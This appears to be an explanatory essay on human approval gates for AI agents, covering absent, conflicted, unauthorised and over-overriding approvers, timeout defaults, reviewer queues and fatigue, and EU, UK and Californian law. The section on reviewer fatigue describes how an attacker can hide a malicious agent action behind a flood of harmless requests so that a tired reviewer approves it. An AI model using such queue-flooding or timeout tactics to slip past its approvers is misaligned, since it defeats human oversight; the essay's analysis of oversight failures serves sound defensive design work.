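# When human approvers of AI decisions are absent, conflicted, without authority or repeatedly overriding

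## How human approval works and four ways it can fail

Human approval is a safeguard that requires a person to agree before an AI system's output takes effect. Companies require it before an AI system makes payments, deletes data or sends messages to customers. Recruiters and doctors work under a version of it when they decide whether to follow software that suggests a candidate or a change of dose. The person who decides is the *approver*, and the safeguard depends heavily on that person's situation when a request arrives. An approver may be on leave, have a stake in the decision, lack the authority to make it, or reject nearly everything the system proposes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, recommends evaluating human involvement as "a control channel with its own failure modes".

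### Two arrangements

Some AI systems need approval before they act. Most of these are agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan a task and carry it out by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An *approval gate* is the point at which an agent stops and waits for an approver's decision, and developers choose where to put it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes one setting in which the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and a looser one in which it needs approval only for drastic steps, such as deleting the database. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a popular agent-building toolkit, gives an example of an agent that reads data without approval but pauses before it executes a database command. *Externalization in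 LLM Agents* (2026) treats review after the fact as a separate control from approval, because the agent has already acted by then.

Other systems only recommend, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, calls these decision-support systems. The person formally makes every decision, but if they accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one. The test in *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is whether someone can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

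When an approver is absent, the important question is whether the AI's output takes effect without a response. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the human a gate if no output can take effect without them, and a switch if the output takes effect by default and the human can only stop or change it. On these definitions, a compulsory signature makes the human a gate, however routine signing has become, while a system that acts unless someone objects within ten minutes makes them a switch, even if the screen looks the same and the step is called an approval gate. Recommendations can work either way. A benefits decision may lapse unless a caseworker signs it, or go out overnight unless a caseworker objects.

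### One approval from request to execution

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to look after its computer systems. The agent finds duplicate entries in the live customer database and proposes to run a clean-up script that one of the retailer's engineers wrote last month. The script would delete 4,000 records.

The software first checks whether the action needs a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out one order for this check, in which the software blocks whatever the rules forbid, lets low-risk actions through, and sends the rest to a human. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Deleting live records is hard to undo and could do serious damage, so the request goes to a person.

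The software then freezes the request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), it saves the tool's name, the exact parameters and a risk assessment, sends them to the designated approvers and suspends the action while the agent gets on with other work. The request is frozen so that the action that runs is the one the approver saw. If the list of duplicates could grow from 4,000 to 9,000 between the request and the approval, the approval would cover 5,000 deletions that nobody had examined. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, adds a deadline and requires the approver to hold a declared role. The approver can allow the action, deny it, modify it or ask for more evidence.

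A human's approval can trigger a new check instead of starting the action directly. *Faramesh* (2026) sets out a design for a layer that controls what agents may execute. Its function Eval(A, P, S) takes the proposed action A, the policy P and the current state of the system S, and returns permit, defer or deny. A deferred action waits for a human, whose approval changes only S. The software then runs Eval again, and the action goes ahead only if the result is now "permit". If the retailer had banned all changes to the live database in the meantime, the deletion would be blocked even after a human clicked "approve". The agent resumes where it stopped once the action is permitted, and receives the approver's reason if the approver refuses.

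The approval process can work as designed and still produce a bad decision, because it assumes that the approver is available, has no personal stake, has authority over this kind of action and judges the case on its merits. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy and psychology to reach a related list. They consider an overseer effective only if that person has causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An absent approver has no causal power while away, and a conflicted one may lack fitting intentions. Authority fits the list less neatly, because someone with a working "approve" button has causal power even if the organisation never gave them the right to use it.

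### Four people on the approver list

The retailer's list of approvers has four names on it.

An approval request may go unanswered because, for example, the head of database operations is on leave. Many systems therefore set a *timeout*, after which a preset outcome applies. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing company agents, lets the organisation choose whether the action is then terminated or held. A system *fails closed* if it refuses the action when no valid decision arrives, and *fails open* if it lets the action proceed. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open because the product falls back to a less secure state than other available options.

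Failing closed can still cause harm. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes *fail secure*, in which a failing system keeps its secure state but may still cause damage, from *fail safe*, in which it prevents damage to data, property and life but may compromise security. A two-week delay in deleting duplicates does the retailer very little harm. But if the agent had proposed to shut off a leak of customers' home addresses, every hour of refusal would hurt customers.

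The retailer can also send the request to someone else when the approver is absent. A *delegate* is someone the organisation has authorised in advance to decide in the approver's place, within stated limits. *Escalation* passes an undecided request to another person or a higher level. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent's execution stays suspended until the higher authority responds, so escalation alone only changes whom the agent is waiting for, and that person may also be on leave.

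The second name belongs to the engineer who wrote the script. The engineer is at work, knows the database and may well be right that the script is sound, but has an obvious interest in not finding a fault in it. The standard remedy is *recusal*, where an approver withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, calls for a register of conflicts and for reviewers from outside the team that builds or operates the models. A conflict can also come from the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview, where the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look weaker. A conflict is hard to see from outside because the approval log would show a prompt answer from a competent person.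 If the engineer withdraws and nobody else can decide, the retailer is back to the problem of an absent approver.

In the third case, the approver is a manager from the reporting team who approves changes to test databases every week but has no authority over live systems. *Authority* is the power that an organisation or a law gives a person to make a particular kind of decision, within limits. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* separates an agent's ability to initiate an operation from the organisation's authority to authorise it, and people need the same separation. As staff change jobs, the software's list of approvers stops matching the powers that the retailer has granted. If the software checks only the list, the manager's click deletes 4,000 live records even though the manager had no right to approve the deletion. Conversely, the EDPS notes that operators with the formal power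 to depart from a system's output may not use it, for fear of the consequences if the system was right.

The last approver is a senior administrator who is available, has no conflict of interest and is fully authorised, but has rejected 41 of the agent's last 50 proposals. The administrator may be judging this deletion on its merits or rejecting it out of habit.

### Reading an override rate

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the AI system's recommendation. A loan officer overrides the system by refusing an applicant it would accept or by accepting one it would refuse. An agent's recommendation is nearly always to go ahead, so an override is a rejection or an edit. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the person reviewed. For the senior administrator, it is 41/50, or 82%.

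Counting overrides takes some care. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of hospital prescribing software, counts an override when a physician leaves an order unchanged after an alert, or follows the alert at first but enters the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. A log that recorded only the physician's first response would miss the second kind. The study rightly assesses an alert's relevance separately from the physician's response, since whether an override is a mistake can depend on whether the alert was a good one.

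Several things might explain the 82% override rate. The agent may be poor at this work. The administrator may be a poor reviewer, someone who distrusts agents or who overrides outputs to feel "needed", a possibility that Sterz and colleagues raise. Or the cases may be unusual. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, another hospital study, similarly groups the influences on overriding into factors to do with the alert, the physician and the patient. The retailer's rules could also be the cause. If company policy forbids deletions during a sale and nobody has put that into the agent's instructions, the administrator will correctly reject proposal after proposal until the instructions are fixed.

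*Case mix*, the difficulty and type of cases that a reviewer receives, can by itself produce large gaps in override rates. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of routine changes and 60% of changes to old, badly documented tables. One approver receives 90 routine changes and 10 changes to old tables, and another receives the reverse. Both reject every wrong proposal and no others. The first overrides 9 + 6 = 15 proposals out of 100, and the second overrides 1 + 54 = 55. A manager who compared only these rates would wrongly single out one of them, although both review in the same way.

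The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) takes the firmer position that a system needing frequent human intervention to function correctly is deficient and should not go into production. That is sound if the interventions were needed, but the intervention rate cannot establish that they were. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) takes a better approach by calling for reviews of individual cases alongside the numbers, on the grounds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight.

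An override rate near zero is ambiguous too. It may mean that the system is excellent or, as IMDA warns, that the approver is rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further, saying that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate "is not reviewing". The strength of that inference depends on the length of the record. If 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 200 in a row contain no error is 0.95²⁰⁰, about 1 in 28,500, so an approver who passed all 200 almost certainly passed some bad ones. Over 20 proposals the chance is 36%, so a record with no overrides is weak evidence. Even over 200, the approver may be reviewing carefully and still missing the errors. An override rate that matches the machine's error rate isn't very reassuring either, because an approver who rejected 5% of proposals at random would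 match it while catching only one error in twenty.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these four failures varies in kind and strength. Theoretical work can show when it is better to wait, refuse or proceed, given its assumptions. Laws set out who may decide and who must step aside. AI companies publish rules for their own approvers, but these are commitments and may differ from practice. Software documentation and code show what happens to a request that nobody answers. Incident reports describe real breakdowns, but usually only those bad enough for someone to write up. In experiments, researchers can plant errors so that they know the right answer in advance. They can test people this way, or *automated reviewers*, which are separate AI models that approve or refuse another AI system's actions in place of a person. Records of overrides come from ordinary work and can cover many thousands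 of decisions, but they rarely include the right answer.

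## Theory: whether to wait, refuse or proceed when nobody answers

When a request times out, the software has to do something with the action, and an organisation can decide what in advance by comparing expected losses. Let p be the chance that the unreviewed action is harmful, H the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and B the loss if a harmless action doesn't happen in time. Proceeding costs pH on average. Refusing costs (1 − p)B, because a refusal does damage only when the action was fine. Refusing is therefore better when

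pH > (1 − p)B,

or, rearranged, when p is greater than B/(H + B).

Suppose the retailer's agent finds that a software update is slowing down the checkout page. It proposes restoring the previous version, but the approver doesn't answer. The rollback has a 2% chance of corrupting customers' orders, which would cost $50,000, so proceeding has an expected cost of 0.02 × 50,000 = $1,000. On a quiet night, a slow checkout loses $400 in sales before staff arrive in the morning. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.98 × 400 = $392, so the agent should refuse. During a sale, the same delay loses $2,000, which raises the expected cost of refusing to $1,960, so the agent should proceed. The rollback is equally risky on both nights, so a single timeout setting for all rollbacks would be wrong on one of them.

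### Undoing, waiting and interim steps

H is lower when someone can undo the action. If the retailer copies its orders before the rollback, staff could repair the damage from a bad rollback for $3,000. The expected cost of proceeding, pH, falls to $60, and the agent should go ahead even on the quiet night. But this helps only if somebody notices the damage while the copy is still usable, and the person most likely to notice may be the approver who isn't answering. If the chance that somebody notices in time is one half, a bad rollback costs $26,500 on average, pH is $530, and the agent should again refuse on the quiet night.

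Sometimes a safe interim action is better than proceeding or refusing. Suppose the agent could fix the checkout page's speed by switching off its product recommendations, at a cost of $250 in lost sales. That is less than the expected cost of either choice on either night. In general, an interim action that costs C and removes both risks is best when C is below the smaller of pH and (1 − p)B. That smaller figure is also the most a perfect review could save: $392 on the quiet night and $1,000 during the sale. The interim action would also be unreviewed, so someone with authority has to approve it in advance.

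Without an interim step, waiting a little longer may be worthwhile. If the $2,000 loss during the sale builds up evenly over eight hours, one more hour of waiting costs about $245. An answer from an approver who never errs would save the $1,000 expected cost of proceeding unreviewed. The agent should therefore wait another hour if the chance of an answer in that hour is above about 25%. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, describes the same trade-off in software design. If the software refuses a request after a timeout, the agent can keep working, but the software has answered for the person. An unlimited wait leaves the decision to the person but can stall the agent. Sending a single reminder after a delay at least lets the person know that something is waiting. The paper recommends that the software never answer a request automatically while it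 is running. That rule suits a programmer who will be back in half an hour better than a shop that is losing sales during the wait.

The timeout rule requires estimates of p, H and B, and p is usually the hardest to estimate. If 2 of the last 100 rollbacks went wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The rule switches from proceeding to refusing at 0.8% on the quiet night and at 3.8% during the sale. Both thresholds fall within that range, so the record isn't enough to decide either case. The rule also treats every loss as money and gives no extra weight to a loss that would bankrupt the company. And p has to be the chance of harm *given that nobody answered*, which is higher than the overall rate if an attacker can keep the approver busy.

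Besanson (2026) derives the same threshold in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling agents, but uses it as an objection. If the penalty for a violation is finite, however large, a small enough chance of the violation makes the risky action the better bet. Besanson therefore keeps hard limits out of the cost comparison. For the retailer, this means blocking whatever the law forbids before anyone estimates what a delay would cost. The arithmetic may still be right where the losses are finite and comparable.

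### Approval as a queue

Approvers can be at their desks and still not answer in time, because other requests are ahead in the queue. Besanson models this with a standard formula from telephone engineering. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and each of c reviewers completes μ an hour on average. The mean wait before a reviewer picks up a request is

W = P_wait / (cμ − λ).

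The bottom line is the team's spare capacity. P_wait is the *Erlang-C* probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. If a = λ/μ is the average number of reviewers that the work would keep occupied, then

P_wait = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

If 20 requests arrive an hour and each needs 5 minutes, μ is 12 and a is 1.67. Three reviewers can handle 36 an hour, and P_wait is 0.30. The mean wait is about 1 minute, and 0.5% of requests wait more than 15 minutes. With two reviewers, P_wait rises to 8.33/11 = 0.76 and the spare capacity falls to 4 an hour. The mean wait is about 11 minutes, and 28% of requests wait more than 15 minutes. One reviewer can't keep up, and the backlog grows by 8 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 64 requests are waiting, and the last of them won't be answered for more than five hours.

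Losing one reviewer out of three thus makes the average wait ten times as long. A reviewer on leave doesn't count towards c. Nor, for a given request, does an engineer who steps aside because of a conflict of interest or a manager without authority over live systems. A team that seems to have enough reviewers may therefore have only two, or one, for the requests that matter most.

Besanson compares the mean wait with the action's *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can undo it before the costs of doing so grow. If the wait is longer than the window, human review is too slow to work, and the organisation must add reviewers, send requests earlier, block that type of action or refuse by default. Besanson requires refusal by default whenever no reviewer can respond within the window, arguing that default approval would switch the safeguard off when it was overloaded. In the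 paper's worked example, the software denies an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more if a procurement manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it uses a mean. With two reviewers, the 11-minute average fits inside a 15-minute window, but more than a quarter of requests take longer than 15 minutes. Second, if the software holds an action until someone approves it, there is nothing to undo yet, so the relevant deadline is when the action stops being useful. That deadline concerns B, whereas reversibility mainly affects H.

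Refusing by default also rejects orders only because no manager reached them in time. If purchase orders arrived at the rate in the example above, 39% would wait longer than 600 seconds with two managers and 2% with three. With a 600-second limit, the share refused would be somewhat lower, because each expired request leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the others. With one manager, at least 8 of every 20 orders would expire unread whatever the time limit, since 20 arrive each hour and one person can review only 12.

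One way to shorten the wait is to send fewer requests. Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules when it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a human. With two reviewers, halving the requests to 10 an hour would cut the mean wait to about 1 minute, the same improvement as hiring a third reviewer. Sending requests earlier is less reliable because, as Besanson also points out, a more sensitive trigger usually sends more of them.

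The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. When agents meet the same problem, they all send requests at the same time, as Waymo's driverless taxis did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and the waits are then far longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that reviewers work as well at the end of a busy day as at the start.

### Reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops the assumption of a tireless reviewer and finds that sending more requests to a person can eventually make a system less safe. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that should be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. A simulated guard let the low-scoring actions run and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance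 of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent for review.

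| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewer took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Experiments find that human attention declines over long sessions, but Turan leaves fitting this curve to real reviewers for later work. The labels are also debatable, because three AI personas that relabelled the actions agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

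The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the requests. In this model, a dangerous action always gets through if the guard doesn't send it to the reviewer, while even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five of the dangerous actions they see. If the reviewer saw the highest-scoring requests first, sending everything could never do worse than sending fewer, because the extra requests would come last. Sending everything does damage when minor requests tire the reviewer before dangerous ones arrive. Sorting would fix this, but it means holding requests until a batch has built up, and urgent ones can't wait.

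An attacker can use the same weakness. Turan simulated one malicious action hidden behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer capacity of 25. Sending fewer routine actions for review made the attack harder but did not prevent it. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, and its success rate reached a maximum of about 80% by 250.

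*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, proposes that organisations limit the number of reviews each person handles in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the system would slow the agents down or pause the less important ones, or the organisation would add reviewers. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions without human review.

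Reid and colleagues give no figure for the limit, but they describe a test that could help find it. The organisation plants known errors among the requests and compares how many the reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. Reviewers can reach such a limit well before the queue becomes unstable. The two reviewers in the example above each handle 10 requests an hour and spend 83% of their time reviewing. Their queue is stable, but if they began to miss planted errors when each handled more than 8 requests an hour, the retailer would need a third reviewer or slower agents.

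### Which requests deserve a person's time

If human attention is scarce, a system has to choose which cases get it. In research on *learning to defer*, systems learn which cases to decide themselves and which to pass to an expert. Early work assumed a fixed group of experts who were always available, but several recent papers drop that assumption.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms, which have far more posts than people can review. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts each. In the paper's model, an unreviewed post stays up or comes down, whichever has the lower expected loss. This is the timeout rule applied to content moderation. The system sends a post to a reviewer only if the loss a review could prevent outweighs the delay it would cause to other posts. It estimates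 that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

Lykouris and Weng prove that relying on the AI alone and sending everything to humans both do badly. Under either policy, the excess loss grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay relevant, while under their method it grows only with the square root of that time. They also show that the AI's closest calls aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. Human review may prevent more harm on a type of post that is harmless on average but varies widely from one post to the next. The retailer could rank its requests similarly. Reviewing the rollback is worth up to $1,000 during the sale and $392 on the quiet night, so a lone approver should open the sale-night request first.

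In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for a language model that answers questions with a queue of experts behind it. The system should pass a question on only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the total penalty for asking, including the extra delay for later questions. As the queue grows, the model needs less confidence to answer alone. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert check, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Under their formula, the model should then answer alone whenever its chance of being right is above about 69%, even if the queue is empty. The queue holds at most eight questions, and when it is full the system sends the model's answer regardless of how likely it is to be wrong.

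That is the opposite of Besanson's default, and the two papers' assumptions explain most of the difference. Saketos and colleagues give their system no option to refuse, so it must answer when the queue is full. A wrong answer also carries only four times the penalty of a check, whereas a fraudulent €50,000 order could cost far more than ten minutes of a manager's time. They also assume that their experts are always right.

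One of their findings does apply to agents. The system learns whether the AI was right only from the cases that an expert reviews, so if it becomes overconfident early and stops referring cases, it never gets the evidence that would correct it. Similarly, when an approver is absent for a long time, the organisation gets no new reviews from which to estimate p.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets experts come and go, as clinicians do between shifts. In each round the system can choose only between its own predictions and the experts who are present, so when nobody is present the AI decides. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) hands cases back to the AI once the expert is tired, and Turan credits it with the idea of modelling a tiring reviewer in this way. In one of its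 image-sorting tests, a simulated expert's accuracy peaks at 80–100% and can fall to 40–50%, while the AI is right 65% of the time, so it makes sense to switch to the AI late in the session.

Letting the agent decide when the approver is tired or away is much harder to justify at an approval gate, which exists because the organisation doesn't trust the agent's judgement on that action. It removes the check without making the agent any more reliable. Unlike these image-sorting systems, a gate also has the option of doing nothing.

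### Should a system always fail closed?

Security engineers often advise that a system should always fail closed. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for securing agents, comes close to that position. It recommends refusal when a request for human approval times out. If the software has suspended an action because it lacks the context to judge it, the specification makes refusal the default and forbids any setting that lets the action proceed on a timeout. If too many suspended actions accumulate in one session, the software must deny the ones that follow.

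There is a good case for failing closed. Organisations rarely have reliable estimates of p and H, and for actions such as deleting live data, a mistake can do far more harm than a delay. Failing open also helps the attacker in Turan's simulation, who could flood the queue until the malicious request expired instead of needing a tired reviewer to click "approve". Under a fail-closed rule, the same flood would stop work, which is disruptive but easy to notice.

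However, "always fail closed" is wrong as a universal rule because it treats B as always small. Errico's example of an action to suspend is an agent starting to replace passwords and access keys outside the usual maintenance hours. If the agent is doing so because someone has stolen the keys, refusing leaves the thief with access. The limit on suspended actions adds to this problem in a crisis, because an agent may propose many protective steps at once and the software would automatically deny the later ones.

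The better policy is to fail closed unless someone with authority has assessed that type of action and approved an exception in advance. Before the sale, the retailer's head of operations could allow the agent to restore the previous checkout page after 15 minutes without an answer, at most once per night, and only after copying the orders. The agent would then act within limits a person had set, without treating an absent approver's silence as consent. The exception should lapse when the sale ends, because B then falls back to $400 and the agent should refuse again.

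## Legal rules on absence, conflicts of interest and authority

AI laws regulate the authority of human reviewers in some detail. They contain much less about absent reviewers, and the main EU, UK and Californian provisions on human review don't mention conflicts of interest. Courts, research ethics boards and government agencies have long had rules for both problems. Those rules don't bind a company approving an AI system's actions, but the company can adopt them.

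### Authority in the EU, the UK and California

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define authority. The best guide is *Article 14*, which requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output and stop the system. An overseer who needs a director's permission to do any of these probably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. A deployer that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more, but the Act doesn't cancel the affected decision.

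These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amended text, which Eduverse reproduces in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps the same wording on authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are non-binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on deployers' duties, which could settle what "authority" means.

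The Act's strictest rule on authority concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule therefore also covers absence, because the deployer may not act on a match when fewer than two such people are available to confirm it. If a deployer has only two qualified people and each is independently at work 90% of the time, both are available 81% of the time. With a third qualified person, at least two are available 97% of the time.

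The two-person rule has gaps. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and both to come from the same organisation. A junior officer might therefore confirm a match that their own manager has just accepted. Article 14 also lifts the requirement where it is disproportionate under EU or national law in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, fields in which someone can lose their liberty because of a false match.

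The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with authority across a whole company. It interprets a commitment under which makers of general-purpose models allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. These roles concern a model's risks, and an organisation still has to decide who may approve a particular action.

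In California, a reviewer's authority helps to determine whether the law treats a decision as automated in the first place. The state's privacy regulations place extra duties on businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making on matters such as loans, housing and jobs. These businesses must give people notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that a process has human involvement only if the reviewer

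- knows how to use and interpret the software's output,
- reviews it along with other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Because the final version dropped that phrase, a business can avoid the duties altogether by putting a qualified reviewer in the process. The authority test is one of the few things that stop it from naming a powerless one. Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* notes that a business also needn't offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

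Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as the legal blog Data Protection Report points out in *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

The UK's approach is closer to California's. Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has treated a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", a test added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says reviewers should have real influence and authority in every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The test may still change, since ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation and the ICO plans a statutory code, according to its *Automated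 decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Under the UK rules, a timeout can turn a lawful decision into an unlawful one. Suppose an employer's software uses health data to recommend ending a worker's sick pay, and a manager with full authority normally reviews each recommendation. While the manager is on leave, the software applies a recommendation because nobody has objected by the deadline. The decision is now solely automated. Because it uses health data, the employer needs the worker's explicit consent, or a legal or contractual need for the decision combined with a substantial public interest. If the software had used only attendance records, the decision could be lawful, but the employer would have to tell the worker about it and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. A token review wouldn't count as human intervention. European guidance that the ICO has quoted requires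 the reviewer to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change" the decision.

The UK's intelligence services face a much weaker test. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. On a literal reading, a decision would not count as entirely automated if the responsible officer had ten minutes to object, even if the officer was asleep.

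The table sets out how the main provisions deal with the first three failures.

| Provision | Reviewer lacks authority | Reviewer is absent | Reviewer has a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26(2) | The deployer breaches its duty | No rule on substitutes or timeouts | No rule |
| EU, Article 14(5) | The deployer may not act on the match | The deployer may not act on the match | No rule |
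| UK GDPR | The decision probably counts as solely automated | The decision counts as solely automated if it takes effect anyway | No express rule |
| California | The decision counts as automated | The decision counts as automated if it takes effect anyway | No express rule |

A conflict of interest could still matter under the UK test because the ICO's criteria are not exhaustive. A reviewer whose bonus depends on accepting the software's recommendations arguably has little real discretion. The AI Act has conflict-of-interest rules, but they apply to bodies such as the outside assessors that certify some high-risk systems, who must be independent of the companies they assess.

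These laws also leave out much of what AI agents do. The retailer's deletion of 4,000 duplicate records is neither a high-risk use under the AI Act nor a significant decision about a person. None of the provisions in the table would require a human to approve it.

### Recusal and the rule of necessity

Research ethics boards are a close model for an approval gate because they review proposals before anyone carries them out. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) decides whether a study on human subjects may begin. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 56.107(e), bars members from taking part in the review of a project in which they have a conflicting interest, "except to provide information requested by the IRB". Under a similar rule, the retailer's engineer, who wrote the clean-up script and knows it best, could explain how it identifies duplicates, but someone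 else would decide whether to run it.

Recusal can leave a board unable to act. An IRB needs a majority of its members at the meeting, and under FDA guidance a recused member doesn't count towards that majority. If five of nine members attend and one withdraws, the other four can't approve the study, so it has to wait. Boards can reduce this problem by appointing alternates in advance, and the retailer could do the same.

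Federal judges follow a more detailed rule. Under 28 USC 455, a judge must step aside from any case in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", so nobody has to prove actual bias. The statute also sets fixed grounds for disqualification, including a financial interest in a party, however small. After full disclosure, the parties may accept a judge whose impartiality is open to question, but they can't waive the fixed grounds. 28 USC 47 bars judges from hearing appeals against their own decisions, a conflict very like the one created by asking the engineer to approve their own script.

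The fixed grounds are a good model for companies. Engineers are poor judges of their own impartiality, but a company can easily check whether someone wrote the code or earns a bonus if the project finishes on time. The broader test of appearances is harder to use in a small team, where almost everyone has worked together.

A conflict of interest discovered after a decision can undo it, but doesn't always. In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), a judge had ruled in a dispute over a hospital while serving as a trustee of a university that stood to gain from the result. The judge had forgotten about the university's interest, but the Supreme Court agreed that the judgment should not stand. It said that courts deciding whether to set aside such a judgment must weigh the risk of injustice to the parties, the risk of injustice in other cases and the damage to public confidence.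 For AI approvals, the equivalent would be a fresh review by someone without the conflict, who might well reach the same decision.

When every eligible decision-maker has a conflict of interest, the *rule of necessity* allows a conflicted person to decide, because otherwise nobody could. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges challenged laws that had blocked increases in their own pay. Every federal judge had a stake in the outcome. The justices traced the rule to 1430, when the chancellor of Oxford University could judge a case to which he was a party because no law provided for another judge.

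California's conflict-of-interest rules let a conflicted public official take part in a decision only if no legally valid decision is possible without them. Needing their vote to break a tie is not enough. If a board can't reach a quorum without its conflicted members, it may bring back only as many as it needs, and it can choose them at random.

A company can rarely claim necessity. If all the retailer's database engineers worked on the script, the retailer can ask an engineer from another team or pay an outside reviewer. It can also leave the duplicates in place, whereas a court that refuses to hear a case denies both sides a ruling. The argument becomes serious when delay does real damage and no independent person can act in time. For example, an engineer might be alone on duty when the agent proposes a fix to that engineer's own code to stop a leak of customers' addresses. The engineer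 should disclose the conflict and approve only what is needed to stop the leak, and an independent colleague should review the decision the next morning.

### Succession and delegation

US government agencies plan for missing decision-makers as part of *continuity planning*, which is meant to keep essential work going through a disaster. In these plans, an *order of succession* ranks the positions whose holders take over a leadership role when the usual person is unavailable. A separate *delegation of authority* gives someone particular powers, which may be much narrower than the whole role.

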